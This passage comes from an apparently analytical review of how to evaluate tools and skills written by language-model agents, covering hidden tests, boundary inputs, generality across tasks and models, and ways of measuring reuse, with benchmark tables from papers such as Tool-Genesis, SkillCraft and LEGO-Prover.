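| ToolMaker with o3-mini | 107 of 124 (86%) | 28 of 42 (67%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| OpenHands | 31 of 124 (25%) | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

ToolMaker looks better when scored by the share of tests passed, because many tests are easy. One of its three failures was a tool for verifying a cancer biomarker. In both hidden calls, the tool ran without crashing and returned values of the right type, so it passed four of its six tests. It failed the other two because the p-value, the statistical result a user would want, was wrong.

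ToolMaker's lead over OpenHands is large, but Wölflein and colleagues designed ToolMaker for these tasks and had to adapt OpenHands to them. ToolMaker also cost an average of $0.94 per tool, compared with $0.15 for OpenHands. The comparison doesn't show how OpenHands would have done with the same budget.

Passing every test in TM-Bench is not always strong evidence of correctness either. Judging by their names, the tests for eight of the 12 successful tools check only things like whether the tool finished, whether its files exist, and whether the output has the right type, size or labels. A tool that returned a list of the right length filled with wrong numbers could pass some of these tests. Several of these eight tools perform calculations, so an evaluator could also compare their values, though a tool that generates free text may have no single right output. Wölflein and colleagues warn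 that passing the tests does not guarantee correctness in real use.

*Tool-Genesis* contains two errors about older benchmarks. TM-Bench, from Wölflein and colleagues, calls each tool directly, and no agent uses the tools to solve anything. The related-work discussion in *Tool-Genesis* nevertheless places their paper among those that measure a tool only by success on later tasks, although its comparison table does list TM-Bench as having hidden unit tests. Every question in CREATOR's Creation Challenge comes with a reference tool, but the table marks CREATOR as having none. *SciAgent* (2024) used all 2,047 of these reference tools as a toolset.

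Tool-Genesis takes most of its hidden tests from recorded calls to the reference servers. Each test contains a tool's name, its inputs and the output that the reference server returned. Using recorded calls makes it easy to get thousands of tests, but it assumes that the reference server is always right. If that server rounds a number wrongly, a new tool that rounds it correctly loses points. Where there weren't enough recorded calls, a language model wrote more tests from the interface, and its expected outputs may also be wrong.

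The scoring is also more lenient than the term "unit test" suggests. The formulas in the appendix define the score as the average similarity between the actual and expected outputs, although the main text describes it as the fraction of tools that pass. Half of the score depends on whether the outputs have the same fields, and half on how similar their embeddings are.

Suppose the expected output is `{"total": 4310.5}`. A tool that returns `{"total": 0}` gets full marks for structure and scores at least 0.5 because it has the right field, but one that returns `{"sum": 4310.5}` gets nothing for structure even though its number is right. To test correctness, an evaluator should compare the values, with a small tolerance for rounding, and count differences in field names as interface errors.

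An evaluator can measure how well a set of hidden tests catches faults by putting deliberate faults into a correct tool and counting how many the tests detect. *Small but Mighty* (2026) reports a similar measurement for agents that rewrite their own harness. Tests that came with the software rejected 25.3% of the rewrites that changed its behaviour, and even test suites built for the purpose rejected only 59.9%.

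Tests are no longer hidden once the agent has used them to repair a tool. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) repair tools against labelled cases before putting them into service. This is sensible, but the final pass rate on those cases would overstate how well the tools work, so the evaluator needs another set of cases that played no part in the repairs.

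### Boundary and invalid inputs

Ordinary inputs resemble the examples the tool maker had in mind, so testing with them often misses faults that rarer inputs reveal. For example, a hypothetical function, `total_for_month`, adds up the amounts on every row whose date begins with the text for the month. Suppose a sheet has four rows: 100.00 on 31 January 2025, 1,200.50 on 1 February, a blank amount on 28 February and 70.00 on 5 October.

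| Kind of test | Month given | Right result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | `2025-01` | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Boundary: one amount is blank | `2025-02` | 1200.5 | 1200.5 |
| Boundary: the month has no rows | `2025-03` | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invalid: the month has one digit | `2025-1` | An error message | 70.0 |

The last test is a negative test, which the tool passes by refusing the input. If someone writes January as `2025-1`, `total_for_month` returns the total for October to December, because the dates in those months begin with the same characters. It is one of the three functions in the invented example that pass the ordinary tests but fail on edge cases.

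Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the tool is supposed to do. Its description asks for months in the form 2025-03, so a developer could argue that `2025-1` is the caller's fault. An evaluator should settle such questions before writing the tests. It is usually worth requiring the tool to reject bad inputs, because an agent can correct its call after an error message but has no reason to doubt a plausible number.

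One of ToolMaker's failures came from an unusual but valid input. The tool it had created takes a protein's sequence and predicts which parts of the protein touch. One hidden sequence contained a mask token, a symbol that stands for an unknown part, and the tool returned wrong values for it. Wölflein and colleagues then put a mask token in the example that ToolMaker receives and ran ToolMaker again, and the new tool passed every test.

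They concluded that examples should be representative of the task, which is fair advice to users. But the second result doesn't show that ToolMaker can anticipate unusual inputs, because this time it was given the mask token from the start. An evaluator who improves the examples after seeing a failure needs new hidden tests to measure the improvement.

Tool-Genesis reports one score for standard tests and a stricter one that also includes boundary and negative tests. Xia and colleagues asked a language model to write the negative tests, which pair invalid or missing inputs with the error each should cause. They also describe a filter that removes tests with invalid inputs or type errors, which would discard many of the negative tests unless they made an exception for them. Their reviewers checked that negative tests were present, but the published totals don't count them separately, so it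 is unclear how many there are. A low strict score might therefore reflect poor handling of invalid inputs or of rare but valid ones.

### Giving the tools to a fixed agent

The final step is to test whether an agent can finish tasks with the tools. Xia and colleagues use the same model, Qwen3-14B, as the solver for every set of tools, so a model that writes poor tools can't make up for them by being a good problem solver. A second language model, the judge, reads the record of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 1.

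The solver will sometimes fail even with perfect tools, so Xia and colleagues also have it attempt the same tasks with the reference tools and adjust the score accordingly. Suppose the solver scores 0.6 with the new tools and 0.8 with the reference tools. The natural adjustment is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, meaning that the new tools were three-quarters as useful as the reference tools.

The formula in the paper is different. With *g* for the score with the generated tools and *r* for the score with the reference tools, it is

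success = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *g* + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the same attempt, this gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. When the attempt with the reference tools is perfect, the formula gives zero no matter how good the new tools are. This is almost certainly a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about how Xia and colleagues calculated their published scores.

They tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model writes everything in one pass. In the second, it works as an agent for up to ten steps and can run its code, see what goes wrong and make repairs. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from 2025:

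| Measure | One pass | With execution feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Valid list of tools | 0.826 | 0.895 |
| Server starts | 0.759 | 0.941 |
| Schema-F1 | 0.688 | 0.867 |
| Standard tests | 0.281 | 0.421 |
| Strict tests | 0.161 | 0.246 |
| Task success | 0.372 | 0.604 |

Several figures for other models differ between the paper's text and its results table. The strict score of Gemini 3 Flash with feedback is 0.726 in the text and 0.255 in the table. In the text, Qwen3-32B beats the larger Qwen3-235B in one pass and loses to it with feedback, but the table shows the reverse. Every other score given here comes from the table, whose caption describes its scores as the latest.

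Feedback improves every measure for GPT-5.1, but much of the improvement may come from more servers starting. A server that doesn't start scores zero on the tests, so dividing a test score by the share of servers that started gives a rough score for those that ran. For GPT-5.1, this adjusted strict score rises from 0.21 to 0.26 with feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash, it stays at 0.26, although the published score rises from 0.037 to 0.255. Feedback seems to have made Gemini's servers start more often without making the running ones more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of feedback, since the servers that started without it were probably the simpler ones.

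### Why task success can far exceed strict correctness

With feedback, GPT-5.1 has a task success of 0.604 and a strict test score of 0.246. Part of the gap comes from the different scales. The test score is the average similarity to the expected output, while task success is relative to what the solver achieves with the reference tools. Neither score is the percentage of tasks finished or of tools that work.

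Tasks also exercise only part of what the tests cover. A typical task in Tool-Genesis uses three tools, about half of those on an average server, and probably with fairly ordinary inputs. In the invented example, an agent could answer dozens of questions with `total_for_month` without ever writing a month with one digit. The fault would not affect those answers, but it could still give another user a wrong total.

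The solver can also work around a bad tool. It may notice an absurd result, try a different tool or answer from what it learned in training. *ToolFailBench* (2026) offers a way to detect answers that come from training. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would plausibly expect. If the answer contains the expected value rather than the returned one, the model has ignored the tool. On an ordinary task the two values would be the same, so an evaluator would wrongly credit the tool for the answer.

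An evaluator can measure how much the tools help by having the solver also attempt the tasks without any tools. Xia and colleagues compare the generated tools only with the reference tools. If Qwen3-14B could score 0.4 by itself, a score of 0.6 with GPT-5.1's tools would be an improvement of only 0.2.

Using the same solver for every tool maker makes the comparison fair, but the scores apply only to that solver. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways a solver can fail with a good tool. Interface misuse is breaking the tool's rules for inputs, for example by leaving out the month. Semantic misuse is making a valid call that doesn't help with the task, such as asking for the wrong month. Recording both kinds helps an evaluator avoid blaming the code for the solver's mistakes, although frequent interface misuse may mean that the interface is confusing.

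The judge may also inflate task success. Xia and colleagues include the instructions for a judge they used to select example attempts while building the benchmark. They told this judge to ignore intermediate mistakes and allowed it to accept clear manual steps as a complete result if a tool failed. Those rules are reasonable for deciding whether a user got help, but if the judge in the final step follows similar ones, an attempt can score well even though the tool failed. Despite these problems, the *Tool-Genesis* project page ranks models by task success by default. GPT-5.1 leads that ranking, whereas Gemini 3 Flash has the highest strict test score.

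An evaluator doesn't need a judge for tasks with definite answers. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) compares three sets of tools for the same database on 17 tasks, with four models and three repetitions. The harness calculates the right answers from the database and checks each attempt against them. For two of the three sets, it also checks which tools the agent called and with what inputs. These tool-call checks are useful for diagnosis, but an evaluator should keep them out of the main score unless they apply equally to every set. For tasks without a definite answer, such as writing a summary, people can score a sample of the attempts to see how often they agree with the judge.

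## Testing whether a tool works beyond the task it was made for

A tool can pass every hidden test and still be useless in the next task. Hidden tests cover the inputs that the tool's description promises to handle, but later tasks may bring differently arranged data, a longer job or another model that has to make the call. A claim that a created tool is general could mean any of three things:

- It works on new inputs of the same kind, such as next month's sheet.
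- It helps with harder or different tasks.
- It helps a model other than the one that wrote it.

A tool can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own experiment. In every experiment, the evaluator freezes the library, because an agent that can rewrite a failing function may score well with a tool that was never general. The evaluator then changes only the inputs, the tasks or the user. For comparison, the same model also attempts the same tasks without the library.

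### New inputs of the same kind

The experiment that needs the fewest resources tests the tool directly, without an agent. The evaluator takes hidden tests that the tool already passes, changes one property of the inputs, such as row order or column names, and calls the tool again.

In the invented spreadsheet example, the evaluator renames the columns "date" and "amount" to "posted" and "value". Five of the 12 functions still return the right results. `total_for_month` stops with an error because its code looks for the old names. Three of the 12 had already failed hidden tests on ordinary inputs, so if they fail here too, that isn't evidence about generality. If the five that still work are all among the other nine, five out of nine is a fairer figure than five out of 12.

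As with invalid inputs, an evaluator should count errors separately from wrong answers, because an agent is less likely to notice a wrong answer. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from SkillWeaver, a system that writes tools for websites. The function, `extract_product_data`, reads a table by position, taking the second cell of each row as the product's ID, the third as its name and the eighth as its quantity. If the shop added a column on the left, the function would return values under the wrong labels without raising an error.

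SkillCraft, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, mainly tests generality across inputs. Its 126 tasks form 21 families, most of them built around a public web service, for example one with cocktail recipes or GitLab repositories. Each family has three easy tasks, two medium ones and one hard one. An easy task might ask for an encyclopedia of three cat breeds, with three calls to the service per breed. Medium tasks have four items with four calls each, and hard tasks have five with five. (One table caption gives three, five and seven items, but the example tasks follow the smaller numbers.)

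A model can save one function with the item's name as an input and run it once for each breed or cocktail. This explains much of the drop in GPT-5.2's token use, from 1.23 million to 0.26 million per task. On average, GPT-5.2 ran each saved function 3.0 times in easy tasks, 4.2 times in medium ones and 4.3 times in hard ones, close to the number of items in each. The harness also keeps saved functions in a separate workspace for each task. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from repetition within a task, and it provides little evidence about whether a function would help in later tasks.

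The token averages leave out failed tasks, so they would also exclude the tokens used in an attempt that a bad function ruined. Other models saved less, including MiniMax-M2.1, which already used few tokens and saved 11%.

A function can run on new inputs and repeat the same fault on each one. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 saved a function for cat breeds that left out two parts the task required. The function ran for all three breeds but omitted those parts each time, and the agent needed eight more calls to repair the results.

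Generality also has a price. An improved `total_for_month` could take the column names as inputs, but the agent would then have to supply them correctly in every call. Chen and colleagues measured this price on 48 tasks by letting models write single-use scripts with all the values written into the code:

| Model | Way of working | Tasks solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No scripts | 45 of 48 | 1.18 million |
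| GPT-5.2 | Saved functions | 43 of 48 | 0.26 million |
| GPT-5.2 | Single-use scripts | 41 of 48 | 0.06 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No scripts | 47 of 48 | 1.72 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Saved functions | 43 of 48 | 0.34 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-use scripts | 46 of 48 | 0.16 million |

The single-use scripts saved more tokens than the reusable functions, even though they were not general at all. Most of the saving seems to come from letting code handle many calls at once, so that the model doesn't have to read every result. A drop in token use after an agent starts saving functions is therefore not a sign that the functions are general.

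### Harder or different tasks

To test whether functions carry over to harder tasks, Chen and colleagues had a model build a library at one level of difficulty and then use it at another. They described the saved functions in the prompt and didn't let the model change them or add new ones. The token changes again cover only tasks that the model solved both ways:

| Model | Functions made on | Functions used on | Solved without them | Solved with them | Change in tokens |
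|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 60 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hard tasks | Hard tasks | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 | −76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | 16 of 21 | 19 of 21 | −41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | 55 of 63 | 60 of 63 | −35% |
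| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard tasks | Hard tasks | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 | −42% |

The paper's text describes the hard-to-hard test as using functions on different hard tasks in the same family, but the table's caption describes them as the same tasks. The caption must be right, because each family has only one hard task. The hard-to-hard rows therefore show how much a library helps when the identical task recurs, which is a useful upper bound but doesn't test generality.

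Claude saved 76% of its tokens on repeated tasks but only 19% when it moved from easy tasks to hard ones. One likely reason is that a function written for three calls per item covers only part of a task that needs five. Gemini saved about the same in both cases, and two models are too few to establish a pattern. The functions did not reduce the number of tasks solved in either case, which is encouraging. However, the harder tasks only involved more items and more calls to a familiar service. The test did not cover using a function on a different subject, such as applying one written for cocktails to earthquakes.

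*ContinualSkillBench* has five domains of 100 connected subtasks, arranged in order of rising difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied substantially across models and domains. With this design, the evaluator also needs a run on the same sequence without saved skills, because the rising difficulty could otherwise hide a real benefit from the skills.

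The results are less favourable when the tasks differ more. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three benchmarks covering everyday apps, office documents and data analysis. The agent saved functions as it worked through a stream of tasks, and for each new task it retrieved the five that seemed most relevant. One version wrote one function from each task, while the other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a function from each subtask.

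Functions made from whole tasks reduced average success from 22.1% to 18.0%, while functions made from subtasks raised it from 24.8% to 25.3%, a gain well within the margin of error. Results differed widely between models. On the app benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 68.1% to 52.3% with whole-task functions and rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with subtask functions.

The two agents also differed in how they planned, so Feng and colleagues gave the whole-task agent the skills made from subtasks. It did better with them than with its own on every benchmark, which suggests that the size of the task a skill is made from matters, apart from the difference in planning. A function for a whole task fits that task closely, and retrieving it for a different task can distract the model or lead it to follow an unsuitable procedure.

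In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding a mug and heating it. They made functions from 200 training tasks and tested them on 134 others. GPT-4o solved 96.3% of the 134 without saved functions, but only 53.0% with 43 functions that were each made from one successful attempt. When the system broke the attempts into parts and merged the parts that followed the same pattern, it produced only five functions, and GPT-4o solved 99.3% with them.

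Guo and colleagues illustrate the merging with two attempts. In one, an agent opens two drawers, checks a desk and a bed, and takes a book. In the other, it checks two shelves, opens two drawers and takes a mug. The sequences differ, but both fit a loop that goes to the next place, opens it if possible, looks for the object and stops when it finds it. The general function takes the object and the places as inputs, whereas a function copied from the first attempt would search the same drawers every time.

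Even a skill for a common file format can be too narrow. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested PDF skills that had developed through one professional role's work. Applying them to another role's tasks lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. One role used PDFs to write executive summaries, and the other used them to load data. An evaluator who only checked that a skill could read a PDF would miss this difference.

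Feng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate generality without running an agent. It compares the text of a skill with the text of *N* tasks:

utility = specificity × abstractness,

abstractness = e^*H* / *N*.

Specificity is the probability that the skill resembles its closest task at least as much as two randomly chosen tasks resemble each other. *H*, the entropy of the skill's relevance across the tasks, rises as that relevance spreads more evenly. A function equally relevant to 30 of the 60 invented spreadsheet questions and irrelevant to the rest would have an e^*H* of 30 and an abstractness of 0.5, while a function relevant to only one question would have an abstractness of 1/60.

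When Feng and colleagues sorted tasks into ten groups by the average utility of the retrieved skills, success rose with utility, with rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.95 for the two agents. Correlations between group averages are weak evidence about individual tasks, and tasks that resemble many others might be easier. They therefore split each library into a high-utility and a low-utility half and reran the same tasks with each. The agents succeeded more often with the high-utility half. The utility score can help an evaluator find skills that are too narrow, but it is computed without running any code, so it can't show whether a function breaks when someone renames a column.

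Agents can also attempt harder tasks by combining small functions into larger ones. Chen and colleagues normally prevent saved functions from calling each other. When they lifted this restriction, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%, and its average token use rose from 0.26 million to 0.60 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96% of the tasks, but its average token use rose from 0.40 million to 0.63 million.

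In a typical failure, `get_breed_profile` returned a record with an empty field for a rare dog breed. `analyze_breed_complete` crashed when it tried to split the text in that field, so `compile_breed_encyclopedia`, which depended on it, failed too. `get_breed_profile` may have worked for every breed that the agent tried before building on it.

Small failure rates also compound. If a task requires ten function calls and each independently works 97% of the time, all ten work only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. In the nested runs, functions often executed without error in 95% to 99% of calls, but a call that returns an empty field still counts as a success. Before letting one tool call another, an evaluator should test the inner tool on every kind of input the outer one might pass to it.

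### A different model as the user

To find out whether tools help models other than the one that wrote them, an evaluator can have several models each write a library of tools, then test every model with every library. The evaluator should compare these results with how each model does with its own library and with no tools. Without these comparisons, good results with another model's library might only mean that the model using it was strong.

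Chen and colleagues tested this with four models on eight hard tasks. With Claude's functions, all four models solved every task and saved between 54% and 81% of their tokens. With MiniMax's functions, the results ranged from an 18% saving to a 48% increase. They conclude that the quality of the tool maker matters more than the ability of the model using the tools. But Claude saved 69.2% with Gemini's functions, while Gemini itself saved only 14.8% with them, so the model using the tools matters too, and eight tasks are too few to show which matters more.

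Lou and colleagues studied the question on a larger scale with agents that use websites. The developers of two such systems had reported opposite trends, one finding that tools helped weaker models more and the other that they helped stronger models more. Each had tested only a few models. Lou and colleagues ran five models in three systems:

- WALT writes a small set of tools for a site's main functions, such as sorting search results, with about eight tools per site.
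- SkillWeaver has an agent set itself tasks on a site and turns successful sequences of clicks into Python functions, about 88 per site.
- Hybrid-Agent uses interfaces that people wrote so that other programs could communicate with the site directly, about 437 per site.

They used two benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, which contain working copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum. These are the average success rates on WebArena, without tools and then with them:

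| Model using the tools | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 39.2% → 37.4% | 36.5% → 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 19.3% → 38.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5% → 46.6% | 32.8% → 30.4% | 26.2% → 42.7% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% | 23.6% → 22.9% | 16.6% → 31.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% | 11.0% → 13.1% | 10.1% → 22.5% |

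Lou and colleagues interpret the WALT and SkillWeaver results as a transfer of ability from stronger models to weaker ones. They attribute WALT's tools to GPT-5-mini. The three models that scored lower than GPT-5-mini without tools all improved on both benchmarks when given WALT's tools, while GPT-5 did slightly worse on both. SkillWeaver's tools came mainly from GPT-4o, which had a reported score of 22.6% on WebArena. GPT-5-nano was the only model that scored clearly below that and the only one that improved on both benchmarks with SkillWeaver's tools.

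WALT's developers didn't state which model wrote its tools, so Lou and colleagues inferred it from a default setting in the code. If the inference is wrong, the WALT results are much weaker evidence for this reading.

The Hybrid-Agent results are evidence against the simpler explanation that strong models had less room to improve. GPT-5 scored about the same without tools in Hybrid-Agent and SkillWeaver, but with tools it gained 13.4 points in Hybrid-Agent and lost 1.8 in SkillWeaver. This doesn't show that people write better tools than models do. Hybrid-Agent's interfaces bypass the web page, whereas most SkillWeaver functions have to find and click the right buttons, which is less reliable whoever writes the code.

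Lou and colleagues then tested their reading by changing the tool maker. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each write tools in both systems, and gave the tools to three users. Because writing tools is expensive, they used only one site per system:

| System and site | Tool maker | GPT-5 as user | GPT-5-mini as user | GPT-5-nano as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, shop administration | No tools | 43.4% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
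| | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 28.6% | 12.1% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 41.8% | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.3% | 17.6% |
| WALT, discussion forum | No tools | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| | GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

GPT-5-nano gained from every set of tools, but GPT-5-mini gained in both systems only from tools that GPT-5 had written. This fits a transfer from stronger to weaker models. GPT-5's gains from its own tools were about one point, which is two tasks out of 182 on the shop site.

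The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because Lou and colleagues chose the sites where scores with and without tools differed most clearly. For example, GPT-5 lost 7.9 points on the forum when it used GPT-5-mini's tools, but only 2.0 across all five sites. The table also contains an exception, in which GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 points from its own SkillWeaver tools even though the maker and the user were equally strong.

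Other experiments show that weaker models can write useful tools for stronger ones. Guo and colleagues gave functions written by GPT-4o to GPT-5-chat, which was already much better at WebArena. GPT-5-chat's success rate rose from 32.5% to 37.0% on 406 tasks that were not used to make the functions. Their system had merged patterns from many attempts into 20 functions and tested each before saving it, which may be why these functions helped a stronger model when SkillWeaver's did not.

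*Work2Skill* (2026) reports another case, in which the skills draw on recordings of people using computers. On 64 tasks, skills written by the small model Qwen3.5-9B raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 23% to 39%, while GPT-5.5's own skills raised it to 48%. Here, the useful knowledge may have come from the people in the recordings rather than from the model that wrote it down.

A model that does well on tasks is not necessarily a good tool maker either. Without saved functions, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 117 of the 126 SkillCraft tasks, more than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, yet its functions often made other models less efficient. *WikiSkill* (2026) likewise found that stronger models did not always produce better skills. Some skills contained workarounds for one model's habits, which could make another model do worse. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lou and colleagues make: a created tool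 helps when it does part of the job more reliably than the model using it would. This is more often true for weaker models, but a careful process for making tools can make it true for stronger ones too.

A shared tool may help every model that uses it and still be worse than one made for a particular model. In *SkillRevise* (2026), skills written with GPT-5.5 raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 16 to 33 successes on 57 tasks, but skills revised for Opus raised it to 41. The gap was larger for three other models. This shortfall is more striking because the 57 tasks were all ones that GPT-5.5 had solved, which favours its skills. *CoEvoSkills* (2026) found a smaller difference, with GPT-5.2 scoring 65.0% using skills from Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.8% using its own.

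### Why models left over-specific tools unused

In the WebArena tests, agents never called many of SkillWeaver's tools. Lou and colleagues sorted the tools of SkillWeaver, WALT and Hybrid-Agent by complexity and found that SkillWeaver had a far larger number of complex ones. One complex tool, `search_and_mark_onsale`, searches for a product and then marks it as on sale. It suits only tasks that require both actions, and it works only if the page is in the state that the code expects. A plain `search` function would also help someone who wanted to check a price or delete the product.

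Complexity is a plausible reason for the lack of calls, but Lou and colleagues didn't split up the complex tools and test them again. SkillWeaver also had about 11 times as many tools per site as WALT, so more of them were likely to go unused whatever their design. And because SkillWeaver's agent invented its own practice tasks, some tools may have served purposes that never came up in the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' experiment with merging narrow functions is stronger evidence that narrow tools do harm.

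Lou and colleagues recommend limiting tools to fixed operations and leaving decisions that depend on the current page to the agent. They also tried turning SkillWeaver's functions into written instructions, which a model can follow in part or ignore. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the functions or no help, while GPT-5-nano did better with the functions. Feng and colleagues also found that text did better than code on average across their 11 models. Skills made from whole tasks lowered success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 points as code. If a tool fails on new tasks but a capable model succeeds with the same procedure written as instructions, the procedure is probably sound and the code too rigid.

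## Measuring whether saved tools are used again

Even a correct and general function doesn't help with later tasks if the agent never calls it. To measure reuse, an evaluator searches the agent's solutions for the saved tools. The result depends heavily on what counts as reuse, and published studies define it so differently that their percentages are rarely comparable.

### What counts as a reuse

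An agent that writes a function for one question and calls it only there gains nothing from saving it. In their 2024 study of LEGO-Prover and TroVE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore counted reuses from the second solution onward, so a tool that appears in *n* + 1 solutions has *n* reuses.

The solutions must also belong to different tasks. Chen and colleagues report that GLM-4.7 ran each saved function 4.9 times on average in SkillCraft's hard tasks, the most of any model, and take this as a sign that GLM-4.7 generalizes well. But each function's calls all come from a single task, so none of them is a reuse in the sense above.

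*CUAWright* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer and can save scripts as it works, also counts repetition within a task as reuse. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent saved 776 executable files and "reused" 192 of them (24.7%), meaning that each appeared in at least two separate commands. If a script crashed and the agent repaired it and ran it again, it would count as reused.

Evaluators who want to explain a gain in accuracy should count reuses only in correct solutions, because a call that ends in a wrong answer can't have contributed to the gain. In an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recorded 54 reuses when the model added functions to its library without testing or repairing them, but 36 of these occurred in tasks that the agent failed. Evaluators of created tools also need to exclude supplied tools from the count. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recorded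 27 reuses for a version of the agent that never created a tool, because they included the tools they had supplied at the start.

Reuse in a correct solution doesn't prove that a tool is correct. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy examined 222 created tools in the same experiment, and 215 of them scored zero on hidden tests. Reuses in failed tasks are worth recording separately because they may show where a faulty function caused a wrong answer.

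### Finding a saved tool in a solution

Reuse is easiest to detect when the agent calls its tools through the harness, as in AgentOptimizer, because the harness can log every call. TroVE's programs import functions from the library, so an evaluator has to read the code to detect reuse. Searching for a function's name isn't enough, because a program may define its own version of the function instead of importing the saved one, and the search would find both.

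Other systems put the text of a saved tool into the prompt and let the model copy it. Searching for exact copies is simple but misses a function if the model has changed a comment or the spacing. *ReSkill* (2026), a paper on a system that writes robot programs, avoids this by comparing syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its comments and layout. When functions in two tasks have the same name, it counts them as verbatim reuse if their trees match and as reuse with rewriting if they differ. In ten benchmark tasks, 19% of 611 functions were identical to a function in another task, as were 39% of 345 functions in four tasks added later.

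A matching name is weaker evidence of reuse than a matching body. In one proof that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined, LEGO-Prover had retrieved a lemma called `algebra_1_generalized`, which states that *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² = (*a* + *b*)² for natural numbers. In the finished proof, the model gave that name to a different lemma, which states that (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *c*) = *a*² + *ac* − *ba* − *bc* for real numbers. Names can also match by chance. Another saved lemma was called `step3`, a name that a model could easily give to a lemma in an unrelated proof.

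Soft reuse, in which the model adapts the text of a saved tool, needs a measure of similarity. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, define one for a lemma *L* and a proof *P*:

soft_use(*L*, *P*) = |LCS(*L*, *P*)| / |*L*|.

LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The bars denote the number of words, where a word is anything between two spaces. A score of 1 means that every word of the lemma appears in the proof in the same order.

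The measure works for code as well. Suppose the invented spreadsheet agent has saved `total_for_month` and later answers a question about the Leeds branch with this function:

```python
def total_for_branch(rows, branch):
    total = 0.0
    for row in rows:
        if row["branch"] == branch and row["amount"] != "":
            total += float(row["amount"].replace(",", ""))
    return total
```

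Without its description, `total_for_month` has 22 words in this sense, and 19 of them reappear here in the same order. The missing three are the two that contain the function's name and inputs and the one that checks the date. The score is 19/22 ≈ 0.86, although a log of calls would show no reuse.

The formula doesn't penalize extra words in *P*, because a finished proof should contain more than the lemma it uses. This has the side effect of favouring short lemmas, whose few words are more likely to turn up by chance. Unrelated lemmas also get a fairly high score, presumably because Isabelle proofs share so much vocabulary. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸. LEGO-Prover had retrieved these lemmas, among others:

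| What the retrieved lemma states | Score | Relation to the finished proof |
|---|---|---|
| A formula for the function 4^*x* + 6^*x* + 9^*x* | 0.38 | Irrelevant |
| *k*¹² = (*k*⁶)², in two versions | 0.70 and 0.71 | Also about powers, but too specific to help |
| The general formula for products of this kind | 0.96 | Copied almost exactly |

A score of 0.7 can therefore mean that the model made no real use of a lemma. An evaluator who set the cut-off for soft reuse at 0.6 would count three of these four as reuse.

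### LEGO-Prover's lemmas appeared in one proof each

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues first looked for direct reuse in the logs that LEGO-Prover's developers released, which cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas in four runs, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. Six had names that appeared in two proofs, and none appeared in three.

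For the 2026 paper they ran the system again with five models, three times each. They looked at the lemmas in the prompts of successful attempts and searched the resulting proofs for them:

| Model | Successful attempts | Lemmas in their prompts | Copied word for word | Appearing by name | Reused word for word | Reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 189 | 583 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
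| Llama 3.1 8B | 212 | 721 | 56 | 231 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 121 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 83 | 5 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 20 | 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, 8% of the lemmas in the prompts appeared by name in a proof, compared with 65% for Qwen3-14B. But hardly any appeared in a second proof, whichever model was used.

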